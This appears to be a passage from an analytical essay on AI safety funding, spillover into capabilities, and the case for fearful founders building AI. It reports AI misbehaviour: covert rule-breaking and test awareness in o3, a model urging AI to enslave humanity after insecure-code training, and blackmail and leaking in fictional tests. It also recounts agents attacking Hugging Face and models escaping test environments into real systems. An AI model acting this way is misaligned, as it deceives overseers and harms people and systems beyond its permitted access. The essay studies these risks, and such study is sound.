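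The programme probably did more to establish AI safety as a field than to solve its problems. It was the first formal call for proposals on AI safety aimed at mainstream academics, and it made the subject more respectable. Russell later founded a centre for safety research at Berkeley with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei helped review the proposals as an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

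### Spending on safety since then

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown greatly since 2015. The figures in *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), many of them estimates, add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. More than half of the 2026 money is expected to come from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and another $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. These totals exclude safety spending by governments and AI companies.

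Spending on AI as a whole is far larger than spending on safety. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, a large part of it in data centres for AI. Philanthropic safety spending that year was about one seven-hundredth of that, though the comparison is inexact because buildings and chips are not research, and safety researchers use them too. The safety workforce is also small. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, some 600 of them in technical roles.

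In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers called in the journal *Science* for major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The one-third target is a statement of priorities more than a calculation. A company could also easily meet it on paper by relabeling its work on reliability and customer satisfaction as safety research.

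Money may soon no longer be what AI safety research lacks most. According to The Counterfactual, the OpenAI Foundation holds $180 billion in equity and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Its author doubts that just expanding today's fellowships and research organisations would solve the problem. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate of $37–100 billion a year in potential giving across all causes, and asks how much of it could reach AI safety and how much the field could use well. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) catalogues 323 events since 2005 and finds that money and research attention rarely arrive together, and that one often follows the other by years. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, that delay could use up most of the time available.

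### How much would be worth spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones began with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so he asked whether a similar sacrifice would make sense.

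In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of several years, and if everyone survives they enjoy the rest of their lives. Jones assumes that somebody will develop AI whatever happens. He also initially gives no weight to future generations, so the result does not depend on the claim that trillions of people might one day live. People should increase their spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would have done as consumption. This gives

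s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk and δ is the chance of extinction. The effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so v is about 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

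For his main results, Jones specified how the risk responds to spending:

δ = δ₀(1 − φ) + δ₀φ(1 − ξ)^(Ts).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and T is the number of years before the danger comes. ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is 10. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

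| Change to the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was nearly always zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

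At these numbers, the spending costs more than it is worth. A person who consumes $56,000 a year and gives up 15.8% of it for ten years pays about $88,000 to reduce their risk of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to measure income by the decade but the value of life in years of income, which makes life look ten times as valuable as it should. If we use years for both and change nothing else, optimal spending at a 1% risk is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the median answer in Grace's survey of AI researchers, optimal spending in the corrected model is 8.3% of GDP a year.

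Jones's conclusion therefore still holds for people who are seriously worried about AI, but it is weaker for those who put the risk at 1%, unless they also care about future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general.

The greatest uncertainty is about ξ. Nobody knows what spending a year's GDP on safety research would achieve, and nobody is proposing to spend that much. The practical question is how much good the next few billion dollars would do. Early money might be far more effective than the model assumes, because so little has gone into the field, or it might achieve almost nothing if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. A tenth of 1% of US GDP, about $30 billion a year, would be more than 50 times what philanthropists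 gave to safety research in 2025. The model also leaves out spillover and the option of not building the AI, so we cannot use it to judge whether research is better than a pause.

### Whether the research is keeping up

Safety research has made progress, most clearly in preventing misuse. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, and the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested. Bengio and colleagues similarly wrote in the 2026 safety report that harmful answers had become harder to obtain, but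 that users could sometimes still get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

Progress on alignment is harder to judge. In September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained models to refrain from covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests, but the trained model also detected more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Other researchers unexpectedly found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure computer code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, even recommending that AI enslave humanity. Researchers who still discover basic failures by accident probably do not understand alignment well enough to promise safety.

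In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This is stronger evidence that safety methods lag behind models' abilities, because the attack happened outside a laboratory test and OpenAI has a large safety staff. Frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning.

The companies' safety ratings are also poor. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published grades that a panel of outside experts had given seven AI developers. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The December edition covered eight companies, and again none scored above a D in that category. The institute is independent of the companies but hardly neutral, since it campaigned for the pause proposed in 2023. The grades also measure what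 companies do and disclose, so a company can get a bad grade by ignoring good research. But that is still a problem for the funding strategy, because research reduces the risk only if developers use it.

On balance, safety research has made AI products harder to misuse and somewhat better behaved. There is much less evidence that it is catching up with the problem of controlling systems more capable than people. In the model's terms, a is greater than zero, but nobody can show that S is approaching C.

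### Having AI do the research

Many safety researchers now hope to use AI itself to do alignment research. The best-known version of this plan is OpenAI's. In July 2023, the company announced a team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" within four years, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. People would first align a system about as capable as a good human researcher. They would then run many copies of it to work out how to align a more capable system, and repeat the process with each new system. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned, but researchers still pursue the plan.

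Automating safety research is attractive in the model where safety methods take 12 years and dangerous AI takes 8. Suppose that after six years AI makes capabilities research four times as fast, so dangerous AI arrives after 6.5 years. If safety research also becomes four times as fast, its remaining six years shrink to 1.5, and the gap between dangerous AI and the methods to make it safe falls from 4 years to 1. If safety research speeds up by only a fifth, it finishes after 11 years and the gap grows to 4.5. Safety research must speed up by about a third to keep the gap at 4 years. Automation can therefore help even if capabilities gain more from it, though a year with an unsafe AI may be much more dangerous when research is moving four times as fast.

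Safety research may well gain less from AI than capabilities research does. AI is best at problems whose answers a computer can check, and many capabilities tasks fit that description, such as making a program run faster or raising a test score. An argument that a superintelligence will stay loyal is much harder to check. In a study by Kapoor and colleagues, reviewers rejected papers that AI agents had produced from open-ended research, which gives some reason to expect the same difficulty in safety research.

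Yudkowsky and other critics raise the more basic objection that the plan relies on systems whose trustworthiness is in doubt. If people cannot tell whether an AI is aligned, they cannot safely rely on its advice about how to align the next one. A hostile system could leave a subtle flaw in its work, and a system with no bad intentions could do as much damage by producing plausible research that pleases its supervisors, which is what training with human approval rewards.

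Defenders reply that checking research is often easier than doing it, and that the first automated researchers need not be superhuman. People could have several different models review each other's work, or use older and weaker models that they trust more. In December 2023 OpenAI researchers tested a version of this idea by having a GPT-2-level model supervise the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, the resulting model performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below GPT-4's full ability. That is encouraging, but GPT-4 was not trying to deceive anyone. The researchers could also measure the result against known right answers, which nobody will have for a system that understands alignment better than its supervisors do.

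The plan to automate safety research is most credible for work that people can verify, such as finding bugs, running experiments and searching for jailbreaks, and least credible for deciding whether a system is safe enough to trust with more power. It also needs time between the arrival of AI that can do useful alignment research and AI that is too dangerous to use for it. If developers immediately use each new model to build a stronger one, that interval may be very short, so people who rely on automated safety research have a reason to want developers to slow down when the interval begins.

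## How safety research can speed up AI itself

Funding for AI safety can make AI more capable. An alignment method may improve a product, or a capabilities team may use an idea that safety researchers published. A graduate student may enter the field on a safety grant and then take a job building frontier models. A company may release a model sooner because its safety team has reassured it. These effects are the spillover, b, in the model above. Funding reduces the danger only if b is smaller than a.

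### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known case of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment research and helped make ChatGPT. The developer starts with a pretrained model, which may respond to a question with more questions. People first write good answers to a range of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers.

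Next, the model produces several answers to the same request and people say which they prefer. The developer uses their choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices under the rule

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model expects people to choose A about 73% of the time.

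Finally, the original model answers many new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the original model to score higher. The developer usually subtracts a penalty from the score when the model strays too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the model might learn to give strange answers that the reward model scores highly but no person would like.

Training a model on human feedback encourages competence along with obedience, because people judge an answer as a whole and tend to prefer a correct one to a polite wrong one. Before ChatGPT was released, Hendrycks and Mazeika complained in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that researchers often describe people's preferences about tasks as "human values", but users prefer smarter models. OpenAI reported the same year that people preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback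 to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, explained and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a model's actions, eventually with help from other AI systems, and train the model towards the actions they rated highly. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to considered this impractical because human judgements are expensive. He wanted to show that it worked and then move on to harder cases, in which people cannot judge the model's work unaided. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and other teams turned the method into products. ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

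People disagree about how much of that success came from human feedback. A critic in the discussion below Christiano's essay called it approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic argued that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft and did as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, and that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on good example conversations would have worked about as well.

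The evidence at the time was poor. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated examples and then, days before ChatGPT, a successor trained with a reward model. The two models may also have differed in their training data. Christiano thought the successor was a real but modest improvement, while a user who had tested the older model in conversation found ChatGPT much better. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling it economically unviable because it behaved so aggressively towards users in early 2023. If Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning, as one outsider guessed, human feedback had great commercial value.

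The two sides were closer on the size of the effect. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano thought this might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, and that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four. The critic thought the extra money would speed up AI three to five times as much as the same amount of ordinary investment, which would raise Christiano's one or two weeks to three to ten. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. Leaving that chance aside, human feedback was worth developing if it brought good alignment methods forward by more than about ten weeks.

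Christiano believed that training models with human feedback had done more good than harm. He argued that researchers cannot easily work on advanced alignment methods until basic ones exist, and that many advanced proposals use the same ingredients. Human feedback also produces realistic failures to study, such as models that mislead the people judging them. His critics answered that it hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad but doesn't correct bad behavior that looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes.

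Christiano also argued that somebody would have developed the method anyway. One commenter objected that in that case he could not take credit for the benefits either. The objection is fair, since the prospect of someone else doing the work reduces both the benefit and the harm attributable to him. Christiano answered that doing the work sooner and in a different way still matters, but this applies to the harm as well as the benefit.

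He wrote that human feedback made models more useful without directly increasing the abilities most relevant to the danger. That claim looks weaker at the end of 2026, because developers have since made much of their progress with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. This training needs no human judges, but it uses much of the machinery built for human feedback. If building that machinery brought the later advances forward by months, estimates of a few weeks are too low.

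### Ideas, people and reassurance

Safety researchers also produce knowledge that other people can use. To find out whether a model could do something dangerous, testers try to draw out its best performance. One useful method, mentioned in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), is to tell the model to "think step by step", which also improved models' performance on many tasks. Developers have since built this method into some reasoning models. A difficult test can also become a target that developers compete to reach. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities, worried that work on predicting when new abilities will emerge might help people create them, cancelling out the benefit to safety.

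Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, raises the same concern. Someone who understands why a model fails could make it safer or just more capable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports this research but has urged people to keep it private if it could significantly advance capabilities, according to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay that criticises such caution.

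The same essay quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's warning that people who go into AI to help mostly end up working on capabilities. Long Ouyang's career, from one of the 2015 safety grants to OpenAI's work on human feedback, shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of research a person is doing. Some researchers also move from capabilities to safety, and we cannot tell which movement matters more without a count of both groups.

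Of the ways safety research speeds up AI, reassurance has probably grown the most. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to release models earlier, but they were more concerned about companies with no credible safety effort. By 2025, several developers were releasing models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. If they would otherwise have held those models back, the safeguards led to earlier releases. This speeds up AI development even if the safeguards work perfectly, because income from a released model helps pay for the next one.

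### How researchers have measured it

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers who develop a safety method should report how much it improves both safety and general performance, and should prefer methods that improve safety without improving general performance. Their example was anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike any the model has seen. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but researchers had also improved it without making the classifier much more accurate. This test is useful but measures only immediate gains. It would miss an idea that a capabilities team adopts two years later, or a researcher who changes jobs.

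In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, asked whether more capable models automatically get better safety scores. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability into a single capabilities score, a weighted sum with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score captured 71% of that variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the order is reversed.

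| What the benchmark tests (higher scores are safer) | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
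| Stating confidence accurately | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, including ETHICS, which Hendrycks had helped to create. A company can improve its score on these just by training a larger model and then present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They say researchers have a similar incentive to relabel their work when they apply for grants. Open Philanthropy worried about such relabeling in 2017.

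These correlations measure how safety scores change as models become more capable. They are often taken as a measure of spillover, which is the effect of safety work on capabilities. A high correlation mainly suggests that a is small, because larger models would have brought the improvement anyway. It is weaker evidence about b. Jailbreak resistance, for instance, has a low correlation, but better resistance might still persuade a company to release a model sooner.

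Later studies support part of the result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse too many harmless ones, measured something separate. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, had found most bias benchmarks only weakly related to capability. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks scored by another AI model tended to agree with each other, whatever they were supposed to measure.

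The exact figures deserve less trust than the general pattern. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the correlation between a test of general knowledge and one measure of agent safety fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. With the 26 models that Ren and colleagues used, a correlation of 0.3 in either direction could easily be chance. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) also concludes from five benchmarks that scores depend on how people run the test and are not fixed properties of a model.

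There may also be no single trade-off between safety and capability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one quality explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three qualities, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, so research can improve one without improving the other.

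The studies agree more on how models behave when given a chance to do harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safe behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. Greater capability does not seem to make models behave well in such situations, so safety researchers will have to work on this themselves.

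### Choosing research with little spillover

One remedy is to fund safety work that capabilities teams would find hard to use. Bucknall and colleagues considered four areas of safety research on which rival countries might cooperate, and asked how likely each was to advance the frontier of AI. Methods for checking how much compute a developer has used probably don't improve models. Writing down shared safety procedures is also low-risk, since it mostly records what people already know. General software for safety experiments is riskier because capabilities researchers can use it too, though it may add little to their existing tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that some safety advances offer "minimal competitive edge", and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

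On this evidence, the safety research most likely to speed up AI trains models to give answers that people prefer, makes them more accurate, or helps people supervise AI on difficult questions. Supervision is an awkward case because the plan to automate safety research depends on it. Ren and colleagues argue that much of this work, usually called "scalable oversight", amounts to getting better answers to hard questions, and that the term increasingly refers to methods for improving performance in mathematics. Interpretability and tests of dangerous abilities are probably in the middle, since they yield knowledge that can make AI either safer or more capable. Removing dangerous knowledge from models, reducing sycophancy and verifying compute use appear least likely to speed up AI, as does protection against jailbreaks if we ignore its effect on release dates.

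But the projects least likely to speed up AI are not necessarily the best ones. Verifying compute use could help enforce a treaty, but it cannot align a superintelligence. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that nobody can work out how to build an aligned general intelligence without learning a good deal about how to build a general intelligence. If so, the research with the largest a will often have a large b, and funders who avoid all spillover will avoid the most important work. Hendrycks and Mazeika disagree, saying that many valuable safety problems do not require advances in capabilities and that safety researchers can leave those advances to others.

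### Withholding results

Researchers can also keep their results private. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that it would publish a result only after deciding to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. The policy affected conversations as well as papers. Someone familiar with it later said the institute had been too cautious, and had feared without much evidence that its way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI.

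*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that fear of speeding up AI is paralysing the field. Almost anything can be described as doing so, so researchers avoid promising topics, stop talking to each other and keep alignment results from the people who build the most powerful systems. If everyone worried about AI also stays away from AI companies, the companies will employ fewer people who care about the danger, and governments will hear from leading AI researchers that there is no problem. That would make a pause less likely.

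The essay doesn't say how much time this caution gains, but a rough calculation with invented numbers suggests very little. If safety researchers make up 2% of the field and each contributes half as much to capabilities as other researchers do, then stopping all their work would slow progress by about 1%. Dangerous AI that was eight years away would arrive about a month later. Christiano similarly argues that safety researchers probably cause little of the field's progress, because they are a small part of it and are not trying to speed it up.

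A few ideas may matter far more than the average, however, and withholding one of those might gain much more than a month. A commenter on the essay therefore prefers to decide case by case. If people must discover an idea to reach general intelligence, the commenter keeps it private until somebody else publishes it, and can then discuss the safety work that depends on it. This secrecy does little harm if the safety work can wait, but if that work takes years, researchers lose the head start that was the reason for funding them early. It also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.

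## Why some who fear AI build it, and their promises to stop

The charge of inconsistency is most serious for people who call AI a threat to humanity and then found companies to build it. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. Max Tegmark, who signed it, accused the company's executives of having "two faces", according to Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In 2023, for example, Anthropic warned that using AI in AI research could accelerate catastrophic risks, while offering investors a "next-gen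 algorithm for AI self-teaching" in a leaked presentation.

The signatories do not all fear the same thing. Nate Soares wants the development of superintelligence to stop, Guillaume Verdon is known for wanting AI development to go faster, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI. They could all consider Anthropic hypocritical even if they disagreed about whether AI was dangerous.

The case for building AI out of fear has four premises:

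1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one person or company does.
2. Careful people will build it more safely than careless ones.
3. Safety research requires the most capable models.
4. A leading company can raise standards across the industry.

It also depends on the assumption, which founders state less often, that one more competitor will not make the race much faster or more reckless.

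### OpenAI's founding

Sam Altman emailed Musk in May 2015 that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. If AI was coming anyway, Altman wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world.

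The founders sounded less worried in public. In the announcement that December, which Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced*, they said their non-profit could focus on benefiting humanity because it did not need to make a financial return. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". They had also discussed a primitive stopping rule, which covered the release of technology but not its training. In a November email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

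Some people who shared the founders' fears thought OpenAI would make things worse. Scott Alexander argued within days of the launch that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing the research would let the most careless developer take the lead. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, answered the essay in an email to Musk in January 2016. He wrote that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit. Nick Bostrom warned in a 2017 paper that openness could make competition so tight that no developer could win if it used a safety method that slowed it down.

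OpenAI became more secretive. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the details of how it had trained the model, citing competition and safety. But secrecy did not prevent a race, since anyone could see how popular ChatGPT was without reading OpenAI's research.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021. Dario Amodei has since said they strongly believed that models would keep improving as developers used more compute, and that something besides scale was needed to make them safe. They responded to their doubts about OpenAI by founding their own lab, much as Altman had responded to his doubts about Google.

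Amodei writes at the start of his November 2026 essay that he joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and soon began to ask whether he should work on AI at all. Other people talked as if building AI carried a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei thought the chance depended on how developers trained their models, what safeguards they added and whether they held a model back when something looked wrong. He therefore believed that a company that made good choices could reduce the risk, including the risk from its competitors' models.

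Amodei calls a safety-minded company's effect on its competitors the "Race to the Top". In his account, such a company publishes its methods so that others can copy them, and shares its risk analyses, which helps the public oversee the industry. It also attracts good staff, and other companies adopt its practices to compete for those staff. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in those practices. Customers and the press can have the same effect. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

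Amodei concedes that the strategy has a drawback. A company does more to raise its competitors' standards if it is in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a note that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. This means that a company could stay somewhat behind the frontier, and so add less to the race, without giving up all its influence.

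A calculation with invented numbers shows what the founders need to be true. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company stays out. If it enters and builds dangerous AI first, the chance is 10%. But its entry makes everyone hurry, so if a rival still gets there first, the chance is 25%. If p is the probability that the careful company comes first, the overall chance of catastrophe in per cent is

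10p + 25(1 − p) = 25 − 15p.

This is below 20 only if p is greater than one third. If the careful company's methods lower the risk only to 18%, p must be greater than 71%. But if the company raises its rivals' standards enough to bring their risk back down from 25% to 20%, entering helps even when the company has little chance of coming first. Amodei's argument therefore depends mostly on the race to the top, unless Anthropic is both likely to win and much safer than its rivals.

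### Whether the argument holds up

Somebody will very likely build more powerful AI now, whatever any one company does. Several American and Chinese companies train frontier models, and none could stop the others by quitting. This was less likely in 2015, when there were far fewer laboratories. Even if more powerful AI is certain to arrive, it may arrive sooner if more people work on it.

People who feared AI but expected others to build it anyway helped to make that expectation true. Musk backed OpenAI because he distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk then started xAI to compete with OpenAI. By July 2023, Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligence that wouldn't do so (Hagy, 2023). Almost any founder can believe that they are more careful than their competitors. If each of them acts on that belief,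 more people build AI, which gives others a stronger reason to join them.

Amodei defended the premise more fully in an August 2025 interview with John Collison, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said that pausing AI was "just not possible", because America's adversaries would carry on and even small restrictions faced opposition backed by trillions of dollars of capital. He preferred to give up a little speed for safety, accepting 9% economic growth instead of 10% as a kind of insurance. A critic who posted the interview online pointed to a March 2023 essay in which Anthropic said that AI progress might have to halt if safety proved extremely hard, and urged developers to assume that it might be that hard until they had good evidence otherwise. The critic thought developers plainly lacked such evidence.

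Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did not say what would change his mind. This is a problem because, as Anthropic warned in the 2023 essay, the worst situations might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists.

The claim that careful people build AI more safely is plausible for misuse, where Anthropic's filters have worked fairly well. It is less certain for loss of control. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic also announced that its models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. The incidents may have differed in severity, but Anthropic's greater concern for safety did not prevent the ones involving its models.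 If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a careful company could fail in the same way as a careless one.

Safety researchers need access to capable models, because some failures do not appear in weaker ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued that making future AI safe will require more powerful AI. But researchers can have access to a model without working for a company that builds one. In 2025, researchers outside the large companies discovered that training a model on insecure code could make it misbehave on other tasks. They used a service that let customers train an OpenAI model further, along with models whose weights anyone could download. Outsiders cannot do all safety research this way, because companies rarely let them examine the inner workings of the best models or study how those models were trained. These limits are a good reason to demand more access,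 but a much weaker reason to found another company.

Some evidence supports the idea of a race to the top. Anthropic published its policy on when to stop in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish such policies. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because the evaluation group now called METR had helped develop the idea and the British government had asked companies for their safety policies. But a leading company can also lower standards. When Anthropic weakened its own promise in 2026, its competitors lost a reason to keep theirs.

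### Whether the companies sped up the race

OpenAI almost certainly sped up AI development. It showed with GPT-3 that larger models were worth the money and with ChatGPT that the public would use them. Paul Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought artificial general intelligence forward by only one to four weeks. His estimate is one of the few attempts to measure the effect, and it covers a single release.

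Anthropic's record is more mixed. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it, saying later that it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. It held back until ChatGPT and other products had made Claude less of a novelty. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised its largest version as better than its competitors' best models. By late 2026, METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and the Future of Life Institute quoted Anthropic's share prospectus as evidence that Claude wrote more than 90% of its own code.

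Nobody can test how AI would have developed over the last decade without these companies, and Google would have built large language models anyway. Still, Anthropic probably speeds AI up on balance, because its 2022 delay was short and its later work has helped push the frontier forward. Under the calculation above, its defenders must show that its influence on other companies outweighs this acceleration, and so far they have offered mainly examples.

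### People who left over safety

Resignations are another kind of evidence, because employees see things that outsiders do not. Jan Leike, who had led the OpenAI team that was meant to automate alignment research, left in May 2024. According to American Bazaar, he said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities. He then joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same spring after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. His refusal to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which he expected to cost him most of his family's wealth, is strong evidence that his fears were sincere.

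Anthropic has lost people too, including Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that the "world is in peril". According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he was worried about several connected crises, including bioterrorism, and was proud of his work at the company. His departure is therefore weak evidence against Anthropic in particular.

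When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he directly attacked the reasons for founding the company. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, and that Anthropic's staff understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

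Two senior colleagues who stayed agreed with part of what he said. Evan Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers had only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that more senior employees were more concerned.

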